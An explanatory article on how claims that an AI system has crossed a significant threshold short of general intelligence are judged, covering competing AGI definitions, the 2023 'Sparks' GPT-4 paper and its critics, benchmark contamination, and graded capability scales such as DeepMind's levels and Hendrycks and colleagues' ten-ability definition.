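# Judging whether AI has crossed a significant threshold short of general intelligence

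## What it means to call a system significant but short of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad and as strong as a human's. No definition is generally accepted, so the term needs to be explained each time it is used. Since 2023, researchers, companies and reporters have often judged that a new AI system marked a change in kind, while doubting or denying that it was AGI. Such a judgement is a threshold claim, meaning a claim that a system has passed a point that separates it in an important way from earlier systems.

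In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, had also examined Astra. R&D World reported that ARC Prize called the result a step-function change in what the best systems can do, but added that the score was not proof of AGI. The two organizations disagreed about what a model must do to count as AGI.

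### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training on an enormous body of writing adjusts the numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), points out that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Developers then train the network further to answer questions, reason at length and carry out instructions.

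An agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats. Astra works this way across websites, spreadsheets and desktop programs, and produces finished documents and presentations. Small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that can't repair its mistakes and gets each step right 80% of the time finishes a ten-step job about 11% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90%.

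A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In the first ARC-AGI test, for example, a system receives a few examples of coloured grids and must generate the grid that completes the pattern. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered benchmark results reasonable for comparing models but a poor guide to what a model can do in the real world.

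A test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model inputs, memory and tools during the test. Changing the harness can change the score a great deal. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% when it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserves its reasoning between requests.

### Where the term came from

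The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that fully automated factories and armies could make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. Gubrud had in mind machines that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", learn about the world in general and reason from what they learned, and stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle.

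Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and a second group arrived at it independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls learning of Gubrud's paper a few years later. The editors avoided the existing label "strong AI" because it implied that every other system was "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also conceded that the new name was flawed, since no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others.

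According to Science News, the term "general intelligence" once covered anything a person can do, including making coffee and fixing a car. Robotics lagged behind computing, and most of the field narrowed the term to tasks people do at a computer, and then to only the economically valuable ones.

### Three families of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to what employers already measure, but leaves open how much is "most" and whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. Some economic definitions are based only on results, not ability. METR's *AGI*, a short survey, lists two of these: $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world output. OpenAI has become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission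 of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, without defining AGI.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has described AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*). These tasks need not be paid work, so following the plot of a novel counts as well as bookkeeping. The system also only has to match people, whereas OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them.

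The remaining family concerns learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, after allowing for what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how much the new problems differed from that practice. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

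A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If a company collected millions of worked examples for every office job and trained a model on them, the model might outperform people at most of those jobs and still need another million examples to learn a job nobody had foreseen. It would satisfy the charter, if "work" means office work, but fail ARC Prize's test. A system that learned any new task as fast as a person, but made too many mistakes to work unsupervised, would pass that test but not satisfy the charter.

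OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in connection with its charter's goal. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra had needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's own test, but the foundation held to this view because the test environments are bounded and deterministic, while the world is open-ended. So even people who agree on a definition can disagree about whether a given test captures it.

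Wording also shifts forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between targets that sound similar.

### Generality and level

Much confusion about AGI comes from conflating the range of tasks a system can do, which is its generality, with how well it does them, which is its level. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, so its level is superhuman, but it can only do arithmetic. The first large language models wrote clumsily and made constant mistakes, but they could attempt a poem, a summary or a line of code. Musser uses these two examples to show that level and generality are independent. Researchers had already combined the two in a graded scale in 2023.

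Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI almost entirely by generality and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". On that view, the early language models were already AGI, and later ones only improved on them. Someone who also requires human-level performance will reject this claim, even if they agree with him on the facts about those models.

A single figure for a system's level of ability can also mislead, because language models' abilities are uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. Around the start of 2025, some models answered doctoral-level science questions correctly but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", so an average over the two tasks would not show how well they did on either.

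### The five parts of a threshold claim

A threshold claim is easier to examine in parts. The first is the system, including its harness and budget. The second is the criterion, which is the property used to judge whether the system has crossed the threshold. The third is a comparison, either with earlier systems or with people. The fourth is the cut-off, the value at which the system counts as having crossed. There is usually also a consequence, something that is supposed to follow from the crossing.

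Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical argument for this kind of explicitness. Majumdar writes the generality of an agent $A$ with resources $B$ as

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $\mu$ is the distribution from which tasks are drawn, and $\Pi$ is the score on each task. Generality is the average score over tasks drawn from $\mu$. The expression has no value unless $\mu$, $\Pi$ and $B$ are specified, so Majumdar concludes that an unqualified claim of AGI is undefined rather than false. The phrase "human level" does not specify them, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which people or which tasks set the standard.

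An invented example illustrates the five parts. A shipping firm announces that its new agent, Tern, "has crossed the threshold in customs work". The system is Tern with access to a tariff database. The criterion is the share of customs declarations that an inspector accepts at the first attempt. The comparison is with licensed brokers, who score 94%, and the firm uses that figure as its cut-off. Tern scores 95%. The consequence, according to the firm, is that brokers no longer need to check Tern's declarations.

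A critic could attack any of these parts. Tern might score 70% without the database, which would matter to a customer who lacks one. Measuring acceptance at the first attempt treats a misspelt address and an undeclared explosive as equal errors. Trainee brokers might manage only 80%, which would make 94% a harsh cut-off for some purposes. The consequence is the weakest part, because if Tern's remaining errors mostly involve dangerous goods, the firm still needs its brokers, even though everything it said about the score is true.

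### Senses of "significant"

People who call a system significant can mean different things. In December 2024, Chollet described OpenAI's o3 model as a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024), which is a claim about a break from the trend. In the same sentence, he also claimed a new kind of ability, saying that o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way earlier GPT models had never shown.

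A break from the trend is a sudden increase in the pace of progress, shown by a system that scores well above the line through a series of earlier measurements. Steady progress can take systems past an important point without such a break, and a sudden jump can occur on a test that has little bearing on anything else.

A system has a new kind of ability when it can do something its predecessors could not. Whether an improvement looks like a new ability depends on how it is scored. In the ten-step job described earlier, an improvement from 80% to 99% per step turns an agent that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds. This looks like a new ability to someone who counts only finished jobs, but like an ordinary improvement to someone who counts steps. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more useful to someone who needs the job done.

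An AI system can have practical consequences without any new kind of ability, and its price matters too. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but did it faster, which let him get more done. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that it did not matter whether models were generally intelligent, and he thought they were useful in many ways.

A system can also be significant because it is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biological research, may come before AGI under any definition. Several AI companies have therefore adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability that trigger extra safeguards. A system can cross one of these while still being worse than a child at other things. These abilities can do harm before many people use them, so a safety team has reason to act on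 a test result, whereas an economist can wait for data on wages and output.

### Transformative AI

One category, "transformative AI", is defined by how much AI changes society rather than by how it compares with people. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. METR, citing the researchers Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, also ties the term to societal change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

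Transformative impact does not require general intelligence or necessarily follow from it. A set of narrow systems that automated most scientific research could be transformative without being able to hold a conversation. An AGI that its developer kept inside one building, or that cost more to run than the people it might replace, could leave the economy much as it was. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages: an ability exists, products and workplaces adopt it, and society measurably changes. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to electrify. AI may spread much faster, since software needs no new wiring, but because of this lag, calling a model transformative on its release day is a forecast.

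### Vague boundaries

None of these criteria gives a sharp line by itself, but the question is still meaningful, though some people conclude otherwise. An old puzzle about a heap of sand shows why a sharp line isn't needed. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, which is plainly not a heap. "Heap" therefore has no exact boundary, even though a million grains clearly differ from one. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that could learn and do every human job as well as the people now doing it clearly would be, whatever one says about the systems in between.

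Whether sand forms a heap depends on one scale, the number of grains, but people often disagree about which scale to use for AGI. Choosing a definition removes that ambiguity, though the point on the scale where AGI begins remains vague. People can then choose a cut-off, as legislators do with the age of majority because courts need a date, even though nobody matures overnight at eighteen. Musser suggests that anyone who draws a precise line around AGI has simply "decided enough is enough". That is fair, but some cut-offs are better justified than others, and one that triggers a safeguard can be too high or too low for its purpose.

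Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's claim to AGI. The risk depends on how far the system scores above the cut-off and on what kind of change is made. If scores run from 0 to 1 and someone replaces 2% of the tasks, the average can move by at most 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.70, a system that scores 0.71 might lose its status, while one that scores 0.95 would keep it. If someone slightly rewords every task, however, the average could fall much further, since a model may fail on a new phrasing of a problem that it solved before. Even a score far above the cut-off is therefore weak evidence of AGI until someone has tested the system on varied questions.

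## GPT-4 in 2023 and the claim of "sparks" of general intelligence

In March 2023, fourteen Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI announced the same month. Later models outdo GPT-4 at nearly everything in the paper, but the dispute about it still matters because Microsoft was the first large technology company to publish such a bold claim about a language model, and because most of the objections apply to any threshold claim about a system that outsiders can't examine.

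### An early model that few people could use

In September 2022, Microsoft staff watched a demonstration of GPT-4, which was still secret. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in "Greetings, People Of Earth", a June 2023 episode of the radio programme *This American Life*, that he had been "super skeptical". The model picked the right answer to a biology exam question, as such systems often did. It then gave a correct chain of reasons for the answer, and Lee could not see how a program that only predicts the next word had managed that. A limited number of employees signed non-disclosure agreements and began testing the model.

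The Microsoft researchers had an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a May 2023 New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times.

The group took its working definition of intelligence from Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994. It defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience, and as more than "test-taking smarts". This definition limited what the paper could claim, because the group itself found that GPT-4 planned poorly and could not learn from experience in any lasting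 way.

Bubeck, the lead author, explained on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) why the group did not rely on benchmarks. The benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, and all of them might have been in its training data. Google researchers had organised one large collection of tests, BIG-bench, and hidden a code in its files to detect whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams designed for people were also inadequate, because they don't test abilities that everyone has. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website that hosted it. But it would not remember today's work tomorrow, which interviewers never check because any human applicant would. The group therefore made up its own questions and judged the answers by reading them.

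### The tests

One task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, the older system, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, put the laptop on the eggs, then added the bottle and, on its cap, the nail with its point upwards. Nobody had programmed it with the facts that books are flat and eggs break. The contrast with ChatGPT is striking, but one good answer doesn't establish how often GPT-4 would succeed with other objects.

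In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn. Because GPT-4 produced only text, he asked for code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific documents. The result was crude, with an oval body, four rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn, but it was recognisably a unicorn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a drawing from the internet. The researchers therefore deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, gave the altered code to a new session and asked it to add the horn. This American Life reported that GPT-4 put the horn on the head. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because even if a TikZ unicorn existed online, the altered version did not. GPT-4 had to work out which shape was the head and where a horn would go on it.

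Lee was most affected by a question about what people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. When they return, where does each think it is? ChatGPT could not handle such questions. GPT-4 answered that John would think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box, and added that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. The answer is right, but GPT-4 may have learned the pattern of the puzzle without any wider grasp of what people know. According to Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), a feature in Nature, the best tests from developmental psychology are so well documented that they are probably in a model's training data.

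Other tasks combined distant fields. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, in which each line had to fit both the logic and the verse. It also wrote a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's candidacy for US president. It could hardly have copied such a letter whole. But no scoring rule exists for one, so the assessment depends on the reader's taste, and readers who find the letter amusing may rate it too highly.

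Bubeck suggested that this breadth came from training on very varied text, which forces a network to find principles that apply across all of it. He described an experiment with two small networks, one trained only on systems of linear equations and the other on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training data, but failed with four. The second could also solve systems with four and five. Bubeck called it a reasonable hypothesis that the same explanation applied to GPT-4, and said it might take decades to find out whether it was right.

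### What the authors concluded

The paper's main claim is more careful than its title. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes the researchers as saying that one could reasonably regard GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". They based this on the breadth and depth of its abilities, and on performance they judged "strikingly close to human-level" across their tasks.

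Bubeck said GPT-4 lacked the ability to plan ahead, and he illustrated this with a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which makes 588. The problem is to change a single digit so that the total becomes 591. A person tries the digits in turn and finds that changing the first 7 to an 8 works. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random. Its failed attempt then became part of the text from which it predicted its next words, so it tended to produce a justification for the mistake instead of starting again.

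GPT-4 also stated false things with confidence. When asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3. A second copy of GPT-4 could often catch an invented detail in a summary by comparing it with the original text, but it had nothing to check the gate against. Bubeck thought that proving a theorem new to mathematicians would be the least ambiguous sign of intelligence, and GPT-4 had not done this.

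Bubeck did not call GPT-4 AGI in the full sense, which he and his interviewer called "uppercase" AGI, because of two other gaps. GPT-4 remembered nothing from one session to the next, and users could not easily teach it a new concept. A user could explain an unfamiliar programming interface and GPT-4 would use it at once, but the user had to explain it again the next day. Bubeck said GPT-4 would qualify if it had memory and could learn, though he expected others to also require a body or motives of its own.

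### Objections and replies

In *Clippers 10/3*, the announcement of a talk at Ohio State University, Petrov wrote that many machine learning researchers considered the paper "a disgrace to the profession", but that he and other scientists found it insightful and pivotal.

The researchers chose which answers to print. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and noted that the researchers had called their own approach subjective and informal. Kamar, who took part in the testing, told the same newspaper that the behaviours were "not always consistent". A collection of successes can show that a model is able to do something, but not how reliably, and a good drawing of a unicorn doesn't establish general intelligence. Collections of failures have the same weakness. Eisenstein reported that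 in August 2023 Konstantine Arkoudas, an AI researcher at a biotechnology firm, declared GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning" because it did badly on 21 problems. Poor results on 21 problems can't establish total incapacity.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that nobody could reproduce the experiments, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the group had used or how OpenAI had trained it. The group had no real answer to this. Microsoft also said that the public model was weaker than the one the group had tested, so an outsider's failure to repeat a result would not disprove it.

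Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* a press release "masquerading as science" in *The Sparks of AGI?*, written in March 2023. Microsoft, whose researchers wrote the paper, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Marcus also asked whether a calculator could count as an early, incomplete AGI. A calculator can fairly be excluded because it lacks breadth, but *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* gives no cut-off for how much breadth is enough, and without one "early" and "incomplete" can be applied very loosely.

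Bubeck and Lee said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw, and chose "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. That explains the title but doesn't address the conflict of interest. The group's accounts of their own doubts are better evidence on that question. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, had expected GPT-4 to be bluffing. His wife, a psychologist, once passed for a mathematician by mentioning a "Johnson graph" at the right moment in a conversation, and he thought language models did much the same. He gave up that theory after many long mathematical conversations with GPT-4. His change of mind suggests that the group was sincere, but they could still have been wrong about a system their employer had invested in.

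### Test questions in the training data

Marcus regarded secrecy about the training data as a deeper problem than any single result. If a model has already seen a question with its answer, which researchers call contamination, a correct reply may reflect memory and not ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found a clear case using Codeforces, a website of programming problems. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems that had appeared there before 5 September 2021 but failed on easy ones that appeared after its training data ended. Problems with the same difficulty rating should have been about equally hard, so memory probably explains the difference.

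Exact copies of test questions are the easiest form of contamination to detect, because a developer can search the training data for their wording and remove any matches. This search misses questions that have been paraphrased or translated. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded test items are widespread in training data and raise scores without a matching gain in broader skill. New questions can also lose their value as tests once researchers use them. Marcus passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a clever test tried on GPT-4 might end up in the training data for its successor.

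Bubeck's group tried to avoid contamination by inventing its questions. This works fairly well for the stacking problem and the repaired unicorn, but it doesn't help with the interview and exam results. Even an invented question may resemble something in a training set that covers much of the internet, and only people who can search that set can check. Some researchers therefore train small models on text they have selected themselves, leave out anything close to the test, and see whether the ability still appears. This makes contamination easier to rule out, but the models tested are much weaker than GPT-4.

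### Two other claims about the same kind of model

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, went further than Microsoft had. They argued that ChatGPT and its rivals would one day count as the "first true examples of AGI". They compared these systems to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but, unlike its predecessors, could run any kind of program.

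Their criterion was generality, and they found it in five respects: the topics a model can discuss, the tasks it can do, the kinds of input and output it can handle, the languages it knows, and its ability to follow new instructions. They gave most weight to the last, because older systems did only what engineers had trained them to do, whereas a language model can attempt any task someone describes to it. They admitted that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but thought a machine without such flaws would be a superintelligence, which is a different goal.

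They attributed other people's reluctance to four causes: distrust of the tests, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economy. They largely shared the distrust of the tests. A person who passes a law exam can usually do related legal work, they wrote, but one can't assume the same of a model trained towards that exam. This concession weakens their case more than they admit, because passing many different tests then doesn't prove competence in the fields those tests cover. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected their conclusion within a week or so.

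Bubeck, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agreed on most of the facts. All three knew that a model could learn a new task from a description but lost it when the session ended. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered the ability to learn new tasks this way the decisive step, while Bubeck stopped short of calling the model a full general intelligence because it didn't retain what it learned. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) likens the wider split over "Sparks" to an old dispute among psychologists about *g*, a statistical measure of people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests. Psychologists accept the correlations but disagree about whether a single general ability explains them.

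Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had already claimed in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022) that "a threshold was reached". He first posted the paper in July 2022 and was describing GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, not GPT-4. He meant that a machine could now converse about almost anything after a few examples, but he thought such systems were still far from AGI. The Salk Institute (2023) quoted him in March comparing language models to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, "off the ground, at low speeds".

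Sejnowski also suggested that experts reach opposite conclusions about the same language model because it may act as a mirror, giving clever answers to clever questioners. The Microsoft paper drew on long conversations between skilled scientists and GPT-4, so some of what impressed Eldan may have come from his own questions. This explanation works less well for the unicorn, because the request to restore its horn gave no hint about where the head was.

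### The same limits in late 2026

AI models can now prove new theorems. In 2023 Bubeck wondered what it would mean if a future model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and in November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled it. Current models also no longer have much trouble with puzzles like the one about changing a digit, because they reason at length before they answer and can try a digit, reject it and try another. They have become better at planning over longer stretches, but they still can't do it dependably in every setting. GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC Prize's test, but most long jobs are less predictable than the test's levels.

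Confident errors are less of a problem now but have not disappeared. An agent with a browser can look up the McDonald's at the airport, whereas GPT-4 had to answer from its training. Browsing helps only if the agent runs the search and finds a reliable page.

Memory has improved mostly through the harness, the software around the model. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) used tests modelled on those for human abilities and scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, a model from 2025, at 57%. They still found a critical deficit in storing long-term memories. Harnesses now make up for part of this deficit by saving notes and feeding them back to the model. What the harness keeps can greatly affect a model's score, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

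The limit on lasting learning has changed least. A conversation ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights, so a user who wants it to know a new programming interface tomorrow must still supply the explanation again or have the surrounding software do it. This hardly matters for an interface that can be explained on a page, but it matters more for a skill that people acquire through months of practice and can't fully write down.

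## Scales that grade systems below general intelligence

Bubeck's group called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI but set no cut-off for completeness. Several groups have since proposed graded scales, on which a system can rank above its predecessors and still fall short of AGI. The builders of such a scale must choose which abilities to count, whom to compare the system with and how to combine the results, and each choice can change which systems pass.

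### Google DeepMind's levels

The best-known scale appeared in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023). The Google DeepMind group behind it included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier. The group reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and it shouldn't require that anyone has deployed the system. It should cover both breadth and quality. It should require a system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional. The tests should resemble things people value in real life, and the scale should mark stages along the way, not only an end point.

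Their grid has two columns, one for narrow systems with a clearly defined task and one for general systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The rows grade performance, mostly by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
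| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online pieceworkers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
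| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

Morris and colleagues placed language models at Level 1 of the general column, "Emerging AGI". In September 2023 they judged the best models competent at short essays and simple programming, but only emerging for most tasks, including mathematics and those that require factual accuracy. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI corresponds to Level 1, while the economic definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4, so people who disagreed about whether AGI had arrived could still have agreed on a system's level.

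A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 assessment and its list of models. Todd pointed out in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that even the update uses the grade "emerging" and not "competent". That grade is weak evidence about current systems, because one of the two main reasons for it, weakness at mathematics, no longer applies to models that help to prove famous conjectures.

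The scale can't settle the question because it has no task list and no pass mark. Competent AGI requires the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, yet Morris and colleagues expected the eventual pass mark to be a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not 100%, since people have gaps too. The difference matters for systems with uneven abilities. In Todd's assessment, the models of early 2026 were experts at programming tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Such a system might pass if the mark were 60% of tasks but fail at 95%.

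The grid also has only two columns for generality, so it treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, countered that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property" and proposed six grades, from G.0 to G.5. AlphaGo, which plays one board game, gets G.1, and Waymo's self-driving car gets G.2. G.4 requires a system to handle most areas of human thinking, and G.5 requires it to handle all of them. This criticism applies more to the grid's layout than to the idea behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target standard, and that range can be wider or narrower.

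The finer scale is still fairly coarse, since ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture the difference with separate grades for autonomy, effect on the surroundings and goal complexity. Claude, with its tools, ranks one step higher on all three.

### Ten abilities from human testing

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published the kind of task list that the levels lacked. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and strength of its mental abilities. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, who had called the "Sparks" paper a press release, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the list.

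That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, summarises about a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total, so 100% means AGI.

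| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
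| Long-term memory storage | Say what was discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained thirty points over GPT-4, ten of them from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero in this assessment. GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Yet GPT-4 had correctly answered the Microsoft group's question about the cat, the basket and the box. The two results are compatible because Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a few solved examples as proof that a system has mastered a task.

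GPT-5 scored zero overall on only one ability, storing long-term memories, but it also scored zero on parts of other abilities. It earned no points for avoiding invented facts (out of four), for visual reasoning such as mentally rotating a shape (out of two), or for inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback (out of one).

Engineers often compensate for a model's missing memory with very long inputs, and for its unreliable recall with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality, since long inputs are expensive and fail on work that builds up over weeks. This is a good objection when a workaround fails, but when one succeeds, the objection conflicts with the principle that only capabilities matter. A system that reliably recalls last week's conversation from its notes can do the tested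 task, even if a person would do it differently.

Scores for 2026 models are hard to find. In August 2026 the project website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to score above 57% in a good harness, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. The scale consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may disagree. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a single-number index that covers 2026 models, but the index combines ordinary benchmarks and doesn't examine each human ability separately.

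Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, but the choice of which abilities to leave out matters as much as the weights. They excluded physical abilities such as touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. On that scale, a chatbot with no body would score 0.5 out of 1 even if it had full marks in every other domain.

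Borrowing the list from psychology prevents anyone from choosing the abilities to suit a favoured model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-part structure with this advantage, but distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Those decisions were made after language models had become famous, so they lack the same protection.

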